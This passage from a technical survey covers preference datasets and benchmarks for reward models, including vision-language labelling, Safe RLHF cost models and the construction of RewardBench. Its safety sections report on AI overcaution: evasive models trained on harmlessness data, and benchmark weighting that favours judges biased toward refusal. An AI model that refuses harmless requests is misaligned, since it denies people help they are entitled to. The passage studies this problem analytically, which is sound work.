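Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, replaced human annotators with GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. They had introduced the dataset a year earlier in *Silkie* (2023), named after the model they trained on it. They gathered 82,400 prompts and sampled answers to each from at least four of 12 vision-language models. GPT-4V then rated the answers for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. The ratings produced 399,400 preference pairs at $0.004 per prompt, which they estimate is about 1/45 of the cost of human labels.

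The answer with the higher average rating became the chosen one, even if it was less faithful. Suppose one answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another gets 3, 4 and 5. The averages are 4.3 and 4.0, so a judge trained on this pair learns to prefer the less faithful answer. The ratings also may not be fully independent. Helpfulness and faithfulness scores had similar distributions, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4V rated answers as more faithful when they seemed helpful.

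GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 76% of 200 pairs, the same rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. But both were judging which answer was better overall, so this doesn't establish that GPT-4V detects hallucinations as well as people do. Some of the disagreements arose because GPT-4V had misread the image.

Training on the full dataset raised the MMHal-Bench score of Qwen-VL-Chat, an open vision-language model, from 2.89 to 3.02 and improved its scores on general tests of perception and reasoning. The researchers then compared 1,400 of their AI-rated pairs with the 1,400 human corrections from RLHF-V. The human corrections reduced hallucinations but made the model worse on some general tests. The AI-rated pairs improved perception but left hallucinations about the same. The better dataset therefore depends on whether a developer mainly wants faithful answers or a more capable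 model.

### Checking one claim at a time

GPT-4V was a commercial model, and weaker open models gave poor ratings when asked to judge a whole answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, made the task easier by splitting it up:

1. One model writes several answers to the same prompt. Only the random sampling differs, so the answers are similar in style.
2. A language model splits each answer into factual claims and leaves out opinions.
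3. Each claim becomes a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" turns into "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. An open vision-language model looks at the image and answers each question. A claim counts as wrong if "no" is more probable than "yes".
5. The answer with fewer wrong claims becomes the chosen one.

Scoring answers by their number of errors favours short ones, because a description with ten claims and one error loses to a description with one correct claim. The researchers therefore dropped pairs with very short chosen answers until the chosen and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average. The procedure still does not penalise leaving out something important.

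Human evaluators accepted 96.7% of the resulting labels, compared with 66.7% when the labelling model scored whole answers. They accepted a label if the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one. Because ties counted as successes, this test is easier than the one on which GPT-4V scored 76%. VLFeedback's labels scored 92.3% by the same standard.

The choice of answers mattered as well as the labels. When the researchers replaced the chosen answers with human-corrected ones from the RLHF-V dataset, the trained model hallucinated in 25.7% of its image descriptions, compared with 10.1% before. The human-corrected answers were more accurate, but they differed in style from the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that the model learned some of those differences instead of faithfulness.

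In the main experiment, the team trained LLaVA 1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in four rounds. Each round used 4,000 prompts and new answers from the latest version of the model, so that the pairs reflected the mistakes it was still making. The table compares the result with the earlier projects by the percentage of answers containing a hallucination. Object HalBench measures invented objects in image descriptions. Most of the figures are as reported by Yu and colleagues, but the starting figures for RLHF-V come from its own paper.

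| Preference data | Source of labels | Object HalBench, before and after | MHumanEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Human comparisons | Not reported, 38.1 | Not reported, 72.6 |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections | 50.5, 12.2 | 74.7, 55.5 |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V ratings | 40.4, 27.1 | 61.0, 54.1 |
| RLAIF-V | Claim-by-claim checks by an open model | 54.5, 10.5 | 67.1, 44.5 |

The projects started from different models, so the table does not rank the methods fairly. VLFeedback's improvement on MHumanEval is about ten answers out of 146, which could be partly chance. The larger improvements from RLHF-V and RLAIF-V are harder to attribute to chance. Even with the best of these methods, people found a hallucination in more than four out of ten answers.

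### Removing the image

If a preference dataset teaches a judge to check images, removing the images should make the judge much worse. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Devil Is in the Details* with VLFeedback, RLHF-V and POVID (whose rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted). They trained scalar reward models on each dataset with and without the images, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

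| Images in training | Images in the test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Judges that never received an image lost only 1.2 points on average, while judges trained with images lost 2.8 points when tested without them.

Some of this accuracy without images is legitimate, because an answer in VLFeedback can be off-topic or incoherent whatever the picture shows. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models that wrote answers, and it received by far the highest average rating, so a judge could do well by recognising its style. POVID's 99.5% is harder to justify, because its labels are supposed to depend on the image. The inserted hallucinations often added details unrelated to the question, and the judges learned to penalise such details. After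 the researchers slightly reworded one pair, neither the ordinary judge nor the text-only one scored the correct answer higher.

The RLHF-V result is more surprising, because a correction leaves most of the answer unchanged. The chosen answer was longer in 68% of pairs, but text-only judges remained accurate even after the researchers balanced the lengths. Another possible clue is that models tend to invent typical objects. Many mention a person whenever the image shows a street. If corrections often remove such objects, a judge could learn to penalize any mention of them without checking the image.

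These shortcuts fail on other data. Judges trained with images averaged 91.4% on new pairs from their own dataset but only 68.1% on pairs from the other two. One judge trained on POVID scored 47.8%, worse than guessing.

To measure how much the shortcuts contributed, the researchers split the unfamiliar test pairs by whether a text-only judge got them right. The ordinary judges, which could see the images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only judge got wrong than on those it got right. They were evidently relying on much the same clues in the text.

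The researchers address this by training a text-only judge alongside the ordinary one and giving more weight to the pairs that the text-only judge gets wrong. This raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. The method requires no new labels, and developers can apply it to existing datasets. Training a text-only judge is also an easy way to check a new dataset before release.

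### Preferences between generated images

When a model generates an image from a text prompt, a judge can take a different shortcut by rewarding attractive pictures without checking them against the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for two red apples on a white plate. One image shows three beautifully lit apples, and the other shows two apples in flat light. The second is more faithful, but many people would choose the first if asked only which they like better.

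Among early datasets, Pick-a-Pic recorded the choices of people using an image generator, while ImageReward and HPSv3 relied on trained annotators. Trained annotators can follow instructions to judge faithfulness and beauty separately.

User votes have since become a much larger source. Arena, the organisation behind the Chatbot Arena votes, has trained a scalar reward model for generated images on more than 3 million preference pairs. It uses its reward models to estimate how a new image or text model will rank before enough people have voted on it. According to Arena, the image reward model beat the next-best scalar model by more than nine points on a 2026 benchmark.

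Arena also describes several problems with training on votes. Users' expectations change, and differences between models become subtler as the models improve. A tie can mean that two responses are equally good or equally bad, so Arena treats ties as a separate outcome instead of counting each one as a win or a loss.

After analysing more than 4 million prompts, Arena found that vague or malformed ones also add noise to its image rankings. If the prompt is only "dragon", an image has little to be faithful to, so users mostly vote for the dragon that looks nicer. Even with a precise prompt, a single vote doesn't show whether the user chose an image because it was faithful or because it was attractive.

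One approach is to collect or predict several judgments per image. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson distinguish six qualities: aesthetics, freedom from visual defects, correct anatomy, correct composition, the presence of the requested objects, and style. VisionReward, a judge described in *Fine-Grained Multi-Dimensional Human Preference Learning for Image and Video Generation*, combines separate judgments into a weighted sum.

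Which image wins depends on the weights. Suppose the image of three beautiful apples scores 9 for beauty and 4 for faithfulness, and the image of two plain apples scores 5 and 9. With 70% of the weight on beauty and 30% on faithfulness, the totals are 7.5 and 6.2, so the image with the wrong number of apples wins. With 70% on faithfulness, the totals are 5.5 and 7.8, and the plain apples win. If annotators cast only a single vote, the labels don't show how they weighed beauty against faithfulness.

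Written criteria can also make the trade-off visible. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) derived a weighted list of criteria from 256 preference pairs and gave it to an existing vision-language model, which then judged images without further training. This needs far fewer labels than Arena's approach, but the judge can only apply criteria that it can check in an image, so a rule about the number of objects won't help if the judge miscounts them.

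An edited image should follow the instruction and also leave everything else unchanged. For *EditReward*, trained experts labelled more than 200,000 pairs of edited images.

### Reusing and combining datasets

The datasets of 2023 and 2024 are still in use, now mostly as parts of larger collections. MM-RLHF is an exception, a later project that went back to large-scale ranking by people. *Omni-Reward* assembled its training data, Omni-RewardData, largely from existing sources:

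| Task | General preference pairs | Instruction-tuning pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 50,000 | 24,277 |
| Text answers about images | 133,124 | 28,178 |
| Generated images | 52,944 | 17,064 |
| Generated videos | 11,795 | 0 |
| Total | 247,863 | 69,519 |

RLAIF-V supplies 83,124 pairs, a third of the general preferences, so any errors or shortcuts in it carry over into the new dataset. The image-removal experiments above did not include RLAIF-V. Its answers come from the same model and have similar lengths, which should remove some clues, but only a test without images could show how many remain.

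The instruction-tuning pairs are meant to teach a judge to apply different standards. GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favoured one response in an existing pair, and three other models checked whether the label followed from it. For example, a criterion asking for a brief description might favour one answer, while one asking for every visible object might favour the other. A judge that always prefers longer answers would get one of these wrong. But a judge might be able to apply both criteria without looking at the image, because answer length is visible in the text.

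Some developers now use text-only data because labelled image pairs are scarce. In *Scaling Generative Multimodal Reward Modeling via Multi-Stage Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generative judge first on 400,000 text-only preference pairs, then on examples with captions, and finally on a limited number of examples with real images. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges of vision-language models, rose from 66.6% to 75.9% without any new image labels.

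This suggests that much of the skill a judge needs, such as following an argument or comparing an answer with the question, carries over from text to images. The higher score alone does not show that the judge has become better at checking images. Running the same benchmark without the images would show how much of the gain depends on them.

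## Safety: collecting labels and testing judges

A judge has to learn when a chatbot should refuse and when it should help. This is hard to teach with a single preference label, because a refusal is often the safer but less helpful of two responses.

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key, and one response explains how while the other declines. Annotators will pick the explanation if they picture a stranded driver and the refusal if they picture a thief. A judge trained on such labels learns some average of what annotators assumed about the user and how much risk they would accept.

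### Harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF

Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons for HH-RLHF in separate conversations. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into a harmful reply and picked the more harmful of two responses, so the other response was labeled "chosen" in the dataset. Bai and colleagues started with about 42,000 of these comparisons.

The instructions are clearer than "which is better?", but nobody judged the same pair for both qualities. If one response is a bare refusal and the other also gives a crisis line number, neither is harmful, so the worker has to choose on some other basis. A comparison also can't show whether either response was acceptable, because the less harmful one becomes the chosen response even when both are harmful.

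Bai and colleagues found that models trained on these comparisons tended to become evasive. A bland refusal is an easy way for a model to avoid giving the more harmful response, and the data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The two parts of the dataset also conflicted, and a reward model trained on only one did poorly on the other.

### Separate labels for harm and helpfulness

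For *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University asked annotators both questions about the same responses:

1. Annotators checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. An exchange counted as safe only if none of the categories applied.
2. They ranked the answers to each question by harmlessness.
3. They ranked the same answers by helpfulness, without considering harm.

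The dataset contains safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs. It also contains 361,903 pairs of comparison data covering the two rankings. The safety label applies to the whole exchange, so a question about building a bomb followed by a refusal is labeled safe, although a filter that looks for dangerous words would mark it unsafe.

The same group's *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has 265,000 question-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts. It uses 19 categories of harm and grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe. Some of its 166,800 preference comparisons have separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and others have a single label for which annotators weighed the two themselves. Llama-family models generated the answers, so a judge that uses this data is trained mainly on the kinds of harmful answer those models produce.

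In the locked car example, the explanation wins on helpfulness, and the refusal probably wins on harmlessness. Both labels can be right, and the developer can decide later how much each should count. Even with separate labels, annotators can disagree about what counts as harm. The annotators for *Safe RLHF* disagreed on about a third of pairs when they judged safety alone.

### Combining the two scores

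Dai and colleagues, who developed *Safe RLHF*, trained two scalar models on separate labels. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The cost model's loss uses the yes/no safety labels as well as the comparisons. With c₁ as the cost of the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and c₂ as the cost of the other:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(c₁ − c₂))) + log(1 + e^(−s₁c₁)) + log(1 + e^(−s₂c₂))

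Here, s is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores. The other two terms push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Suppose both responses are harmful and the model gives them costs of 1 and −1. The order is right, so the first term is only 0.13. But the second response should have a positive cost, so the third term is 1.31. If the model raises both costs by 2, the first term stays the same and the third falls to 0.31. A cost therefore has a meaningful zero, unlike an ordinary reward score, and developers can use it to judge whether a response is acceptable as well as which of two is worse.

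During RLHF, the two scores become one:

score = (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

The weight λ rises while the chatbot's average cost is above a chosen limit and falls when the average is below it. The table gives invented scores for three replies to the locked car question.

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to open the car | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
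| Refuses | −2 | −1 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Explains how to reach roadside assistance | 1 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The explanation ranks above the refusal only at the lower weight. The reply about roadside assistance ranks above the refusal at any weight, because it is just as safe and more helpful. With separate labels, a developer can change the weight without asking annotators to relabel the replies.

One weakness is that the limit applies to the average. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response is seriously harmful.

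### When a harmless image and question are harmful together

When a request includes an image, a judge may not be able to tell from the text alone whether the request is safe. Suppose a photo shows a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia-based cleaner, and the user asks, "Can I mix these for a stronger clean?" The photo and the question are both ordinary, but the mixture gives off toxic gas. If the photo shows vinegar and water instead, the right answer to the same question is simply yes.

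*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a large preference dataset for this kind of problem. Each of its 100,788 examples has an image, a question, a chosen response and a rejected one. The examples cover six broad domains of harm, divided into 13 categories and 53 subcategories. Twelve vision-language models wrote the responses, so they are more varied than responses from a single model family. But each example has a single preferred response, so the label again doesn't show the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

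*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji et al., 2025) introduced *BeaverTails-V*, which applies the two-label approach to images. Annotators compare responses separately for helpfulness and safety, so developers can train a reward model and a cost model for images as they do for text. The dataset also includes harm grades of minor, moderate or severe.

As with other image data, safety data can teach a judge to ignore the image. If the chosen response is nearly always the one with a warning, the judge can learn to prefer warnings. It would then correctly prefer a warning about the bleach, but also wrongly prefer one about vinegar. Preference pairs that repeat a question with a dangerous photo and a harmless one would expose this, because the preferred response changes with the photo.

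### Testing judges in both directions

Text benchmarks also need harmless requests. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) included both harmful and harmless requests in RewardBench, which they described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. The benchmark's safety section has 740 pairs in five subsets.

| Subset | Pairs | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal |
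| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Refusal |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Refusal |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | Answer |

XSTest is an existing collection of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. Its harmless prompts contain words that might trigger a refusal, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process. A judge that favors refusals whenever such words appear will do well on the first four subsets and badly on the last.

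A judge that always prefers the refusal scores 100% on harmful requests and 0% on harmless ones, and a judge that always prefers the answer gets the reverse. If both kinds of request count equally, each judge averages 50%, the same as random guessing.

In 2024, some judges favored refusals and others favored answers. The table averages scores on the four refusal subsets, weighted by subset size. The last column is the simple average of the refusal and answering scores.

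| Judge | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Published safety score | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 92% | 87% | 92.2% | 90% |
| Tulu 2 70B | 81% | 90% | 83.9% | 86% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 89% | 57% | 82.6% | 73% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 86% | 42% | 76.3% | 64% |
| UltraRM 13B | 39% | 95% | 54.3% | 67% |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 41% | 92% | 52.9% | 67% |

Tulu 2 and StableLM 2 are about one point apart on the published score. With equal weights, the gap is 13 points, because StableLM 2 rates the refusal higher in more than 40% of the harmless cases. Qwen1.5 ranks far above UltraRM on the published score but slightly below it with equal weights. Neither would be a good choice for training a chatbot, because each would harm it in a different way.

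Larger models did not consistently score higher on safety. Among judges based on Tulu 2, the safety score rose from 73.3% at 7 billion parameters to 83.9% at 70 billion, but among those based on Qwen1.5, it fell from 74.8% at 7 billion to 72.0% at 72 billion.

Two versions of Zephyr, a small chatbot, differed only in how the developers had filtered the UltraFeedback dataset, yet one scored 74.3% on safety and the other 61.0%. Lambert and colleagues attribute the difference to the removal of refusals from the data. Because Zephyr was trained with DPO, the same model is both judge and chatbot, so they suggest using RewardBench as a quick check on the safety of DPO chatbots.

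### How weights can reward a bias towards refusal

RewardBench has nearly twice as many harmful requests as harmless ones, so a judge that always prefers refusals would score 66% if every pair counted equally. It would score 79% under the published averaging, which appears to swap the weights of the two XSTest subsets. The published averages match the subset scores only if the requests that deserve a refusal have a weight of 250 and the harmless ones have a weight of 154. The subset scores fit the sizes in the first table, so the mistake seems to be in the averaging.

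For a more realistic judge, suppose the refusal's score minus the answer's score averages 1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The judge is then right 84% of the time on both. Adding 1 to the score of every refusal changes the averages to 2 and 0, so accuracy rises to 98% on harmful requests and falls to 50% on harmless ones, although the judge is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

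| Judge | Harmful | Harmless | Equal weight | Every pair equal | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Biased towards refusal | 98% | 50% | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| Always refuses | 100% | 0% | 50% | 66% | 79% |
| Always answers | 0% | 100% | 50% | 34% | 21% |

The bias lowers the judge's score by ten points with equal weights but raises it by four with the published weights, so a developer choosing between these judges by their safety score would pick the one that guesses on harmless requests. Reporting the two accuracies separately avoids the problem. If a benchmark must report a single number, the lower accuracy is stricter than the average, and it gives both judges in the last two rows a zero.

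### RewardBench 2 and its 450 safety items

The safety part of *RewardBench 2* is harder to interpret because it doesn't measure over-refusal, though Malik and colleagues present it as a test of whether judges comply or refuse correctly. Its 450 prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when chatbots should decline. By their description, each item has one response that declines and three that comply, and the one that declines is always correct. A judge that always prefers refusals would therefore score close to 100%.

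The researchers tried to make the correct answers uncontroversial. They left out CoCoNot's categories for subjective questions, underspecified requests, requests that treat the model as human, and requests for media that the model can't handle. GPT-4o classified the responses using a separate rubric for each remaining category, some of which allow a partial refusal. The researchers then checked every item themselves.

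Bad responses were hard to find because most recent chatbots already declined when they should. The test items therefore include responses from older and deliberately less safe models, and from other models given system prompts to make them comply. As a result, a judge could get many items right by recognising a weaker model's style or the apology at the start of a refusal.

Scores were high from the beginning. The best judge in the published table, a Skywork reward model based on Gemma 2 27B, scored 96.9%. Among general-purpose models used as generative judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.1% and Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5%. The Skywork model may be better at recognising harmful requests, or it may favour refusals more strongly. A test with harmless requests could distinguish these explanations. The developers' safety filters may also have blocked some prompts sent to commercial models.

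The same uncertainty affects the benchmark's comparisons of training data and starting models, because a higher safety score could reflect better judgment or just a greater preference for refusals. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from a Tulu 3 chatbot with 8 billion parameters, using two collections of preference pairs. Safety accuracy was 81.1% with the Tulu collection, 88.0% with the Skywork collection and 89.8% with both. For a Qwen model, the figures were 78.4%, 83.6% and 79.8%, so combining the collections didn't always help. Reward models that started from later versions of the Tulu chatbot scored about 86%, below the 89.8% from the earlier version.

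### Safety judgments when the wording changes

A more recent test, *Reward Auditor*, covers both directions. It audits 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a text benchmark with separate subsets for safety requests that should be answered and those that should be refused. It makes changes that should not affect the verdict, such as adding typos or an irrelevant link to the prompt, or translating the responses. It then measures whether the judge's confidence in the better response falls.

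Most judges were stable in mathematics and code but much less stable in general chat and both safety subsets. FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, was particularly stable on code but had significant weaknesses on safety, even though it had scored 87.8% on RewardBench's safety section. A good score on the original wording therefore did not guarantee stable judgments.

The researchers think safety is harder because the right verdict is more subjective and depends more on context. Another possible reason is that judges recognise refusals mainly by their usual phrases, which translation changes, whereas a wrong calculation is still wrong in any language.

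The audit measures confidence, not accuracy, so a judge can do badly on it without changing any verdicts. A loss of confidence can still matter in RLHF, because training uses the scores themselves. The researchers trained chatbots with some of the audited judges, but only on general dialogue. They did not test whether a judge with unstable safety scores produces a less safe chatbot.

### Stereotypes and hateful memes

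For safety, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests judges that see images on social bias and hateful memes. It uses an existing dataset for each topic and takes the correct answers from the datasets' labels.

The 508 bias items come from PAIRS. A typical one shows a picture of a person and asks whether the person is rich or poor. The chosen answer is "unclear", because you can't tell from appearance alone, and the rejected answer is either "rich" or "poor". The 500 toxicity items ask whether a meme is mean, and the two answers are "yes" and "no". The table gives pairwise accuracy for judges from 2024 and earlier.

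| Judge | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.5% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Aria | 46.1% | 54.4% |
| Molmo 7B | 34.8% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 20.9% | 50.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 20.1% | 50.0% |

Llama 3.2 11B chose "unclear" in only about 106 of the 508 bias items. Choosing at random would have given about 254, so the judge consistently preferred the unjustified answer. A developer who used it to train a chatbot on such questions would reward the chatbot for guessing people's wealth from their appearance.

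The judge may have scored low because it prefers any definite answer to "unclear", whoever is in the picture, and not because it relies on stereotypes. The test would also miss the opposite tendency, since a judge that always chose "unclear" would score 100%. Adding questions that can be answered from the picture, such as whether the person is wearing a hat, would reveal both tendencies. A more direct test of stereotyping would compare verdicts on pictures that differ only in the person's race or gender.

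The larger Llama model scored 52.0%, much better than 20.9% but about the same as guessing. Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have more relevant knowledge. They also mention earlier research in which models did worse than chance on difficult tasks until they reached a certain size.

On toxicity, the best judge was right only 60.6% of the time. With 500 items, chance can move a score by about four points in either direction. The bottom four toxicity scores in the table are therefore consistent with guessing, and the order of the top three is uncertain. Memes are difficult partly because the words and the picture can each be harmless while the combination is insulting, as in the question about cleaning products.

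The benchmark by Yasunaga and colleagues tests whether a judge can classify hateful memes, but a judge that recognises one might still prefer a chatbot that helps someone make another. The benchmark leaves refusals to future work, so a high safety score is not evidence that a judge handles dangerous requests or avoids over-refusal. The public version covers even less because the meme dataset's licence does not allow redistribution. Anyone who runs only the released data gets a safety score based entirely on the bias questions.

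## How text benchmarks are built and scored

RewardBench has five sections, which cover ordinary chat, trick questions, safety, reasoning, and pairs of responses from older test sets. Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested reward models on pairs held back from existing preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues point out that annotators often disagree about such pairs, which limits accuracy to 60–70%, and that newer datasets such as UltraFeedback came with no test pairs. They built most of RewardBench from pairs in which one response is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug in the other response's code.

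### RewardBench's pairs and weights

The sections differ in size and in what separates the two responses.

| Section | Pairs | Main sources | Typical difference between the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval, MT Bench | A strong model wrote one and a weaker model the other |
| Chat Hard | 456 | LLMBar, MT Bench | One answers the question, and the other looks good but answers a different one |
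| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, new refusal data | One refuses and the other complies |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | PRM800K (mathematics), HumanEvalPack (code) | One is correct and the other contains an error |
| Prior Sets | 17,154 | Four older preference test sets | Annotators or Reddit users preferred one |

The Chat pairs were easy from the start. One subset compares responses from GPT-4 Turbo with those from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, and the chosen responses average 2,283 characters while the rejected ones average 646. Of the 20 best open models in 2024, 18 scored above 90% on Chat, but none reached 77% on Chat Hard.

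In the mathematics pairs, the chosen answer is a reference solution and the rejected one is a language model's faulty attempt, so a reward model may pick the chosen answer in some pairs by style alone.

The final score is a weighted average of the five section scores. Prior Sets counts half as much as the others because its labels are noisy and its tasks are loosely defined. For ArmoRM, the best open model in 2024, the calculation is:

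(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

Chat has a quarter as many pairs as Reasoning but the same weight, so one mistake in Chat lowers the overall score about as much as four in Reasoning. Within Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally, although there are 984 code pairs and 447 mathematics pairs.

### Why RewardBench lost its value

Scores rose quickly. ArmoRM averages 90.8% without Prior Sets, which some later papers leave out. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues reported that a model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 reward models. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a Skywork model at 97.8%. When the best judges make so few mistakes, a handful of wrong labels can change which one ranks first.

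Most of the prompts also came from public chatbot tests, such as AlpacaEval and MT Bench, that developers were already using before RewardBench existed.

Some of those prompts ended up in training data. Lambert reported on GitHub, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, that some of the top models had trained on preference data that accidentally overlapped with the benchmark. The overlap came from Magpie, a method that gives a chat model an empty conversation and has it generate the user's request. The blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* quotes his tentative explanation that Meta had probably trained on some of the prompts. If so, Meta's model reproduced them as user requests, which then entered Skywork's preference data.

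Skywork removed 4,957 of the roughly 80,000 pairs in its collection, about 6%, after searching for sequences of words that also appear in RewardBench's prompts. Such a search finds copied text but can miss a paraphrase or a translation. The overlap was in the prompts, so the models' training data had included some of the benchmark's questions but not necessarily its answers.

Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scores 75.8% on RewardBench 2 in its original version and 75.3% in the version trained without the overlapping pairs, so the overlap gave no clear advantage on new prompts. These scores don't show how many points the overlap added on RewardBench itself.

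A developer can also tune a judge to a benchmark without training on any of its items, by keeping whichever training data raises the score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated less closely among other developers' models than among their own. They see this as a possible sign that other developers had tuned to the first version. However, Malik and colleagues built their models from only a few starting models and two collections of training data, so one would expect those models to behave more alike anyway.

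RewardBench's problems can also affect RM-Bench, ReWordBench and M-RewardBench, which changed the style, wording or language of the items but took their prompts from the same pool.

### Where RewardBench 2's items come from

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased ones from WildChat, a project that records people's chatbot conversations with their consent. Malik and colleagues took the safety prompts from an existing dataset and wrote the prompts for the Ties domain themselves, with help from AI models.

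The benchmark began with about 3,000 prompts, minus those that were unsuitable or could not be labelled reliably. The final set was checked against 20 widely used chatbot tests, and no overlap was found. This makes it more meaningful to compare a judge's benchmark score with how well a chatbot trained on that judge's scores performs on those tests.

Twenty models and some human authors wrote the responses. The researchers wanted this variety because a reward model may favour text from the language model it started from. To test this, they had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, then compared the rankings. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked responses from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. A benchmark with responses from only one family would help or hurt judges from that family, depending on whether those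 responses were mostly chosen or rejected.

### How each domain decides which answer is right

| Domain | Items | How the researchers established the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked the instruction, and people checked the quality |
| Mathematics | 183 | Models voted on the answer, and people checked every item |
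| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied a written rubric, and people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | The rejected responses answered a different prompt |
| Ties | 102 | People checked lists of correct and incorrect answers |

**Factuality.** The researchers collected ordinary responses and others from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each response accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was most accurate. If Claude didn't pick the response GPT-4o had labelled accurate, they dropped the item, which removed about 30% of items.

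Agreement between two AI judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge mislabels 10% of responses. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of responses and both are right on 81%, so only 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If half of each judge's errors are shared, the figure is 5.6%. Dropping the responses they disagree on also removes questions that are difficult for one of the judges, so the remaining items may be easier than factual questions in general.

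Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choice had matched the label on every item that survived this filter, but the model scored only 73.3% when the researchers later tested it as a judge on the same domain. They had asked it for the most accurate response when filtering, but for the best response or a rating of each one when testing. Other qualities may have affected Claude's choices when the question was broader, or its judgments may have been inconsistent. Either way, a low score in this domain doesn't prove that a judge can't detect the errors.

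The domain was hardest for judges when the rejected responses contained only natural errors. Deliberate errors, which appear in more than half of the items, were apparently easier to detect.

**Precise instruction following.** Each prompt ends with an instruction that a program can check, such as "answer without the letter u". In one item, a user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The chosen response does this, while the rejected ones leave some sentences without an emoji.

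A program can check whether a response follows an instruction, but not whether the response is good. If the instruction is to avoid the letter "u", a clumsy answer that does so might be less useful than a clear one that contains the letter once. The researchers therefore took all four responses from the same model, dropped the strictest instructions and checked by hand that following the instruction had not made the chosen response worse. Programs can also make mistakes in edge cases, for example by treating the full stop in an abbreviation as the end of a sentence.

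Eight models answered each mathematics question five times, and the most common of the 40 answers became the provisional correct answer. A small Llama model judged which responses matched it. Matching can be hard because the same answer may be given in different units or rounded differently. Since even strong models made mistakes, the researchers checked every item themselves.

A majority vote fails when most models make the same mistake, and 40 answers from eight models are much weaker evidence than 40 independent answers. The manual check should catch many of these errors. The method may still leave out the hardest questions, because the vote can't identify the correct answer when most models get it wrong. It also compares only final answers, so a chosen response can reach the right result by faulty reasoning.

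**Safety.** A rubric makes labels more consistent, but someone has to decide what it should allow. Even if GPT-4o applied the rubric perfectly, a developer with a more permissive policy would disagree with some labels, as in the tattoo gun example.

**Focus.** A language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and other models answered the rewritten versions. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three rejected responses discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, its environmental impact and changes in public opinion, so they are related to the question but don't answer it.

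The researchers checked that this method worked in general but did not verify every item. If a rewrite barely changed the question, a "rejected" response might be a good answer to the original. This was probably rare, since the top judge in the published table picks the response labelled as better 98.4% of the time.

### One right answer among four

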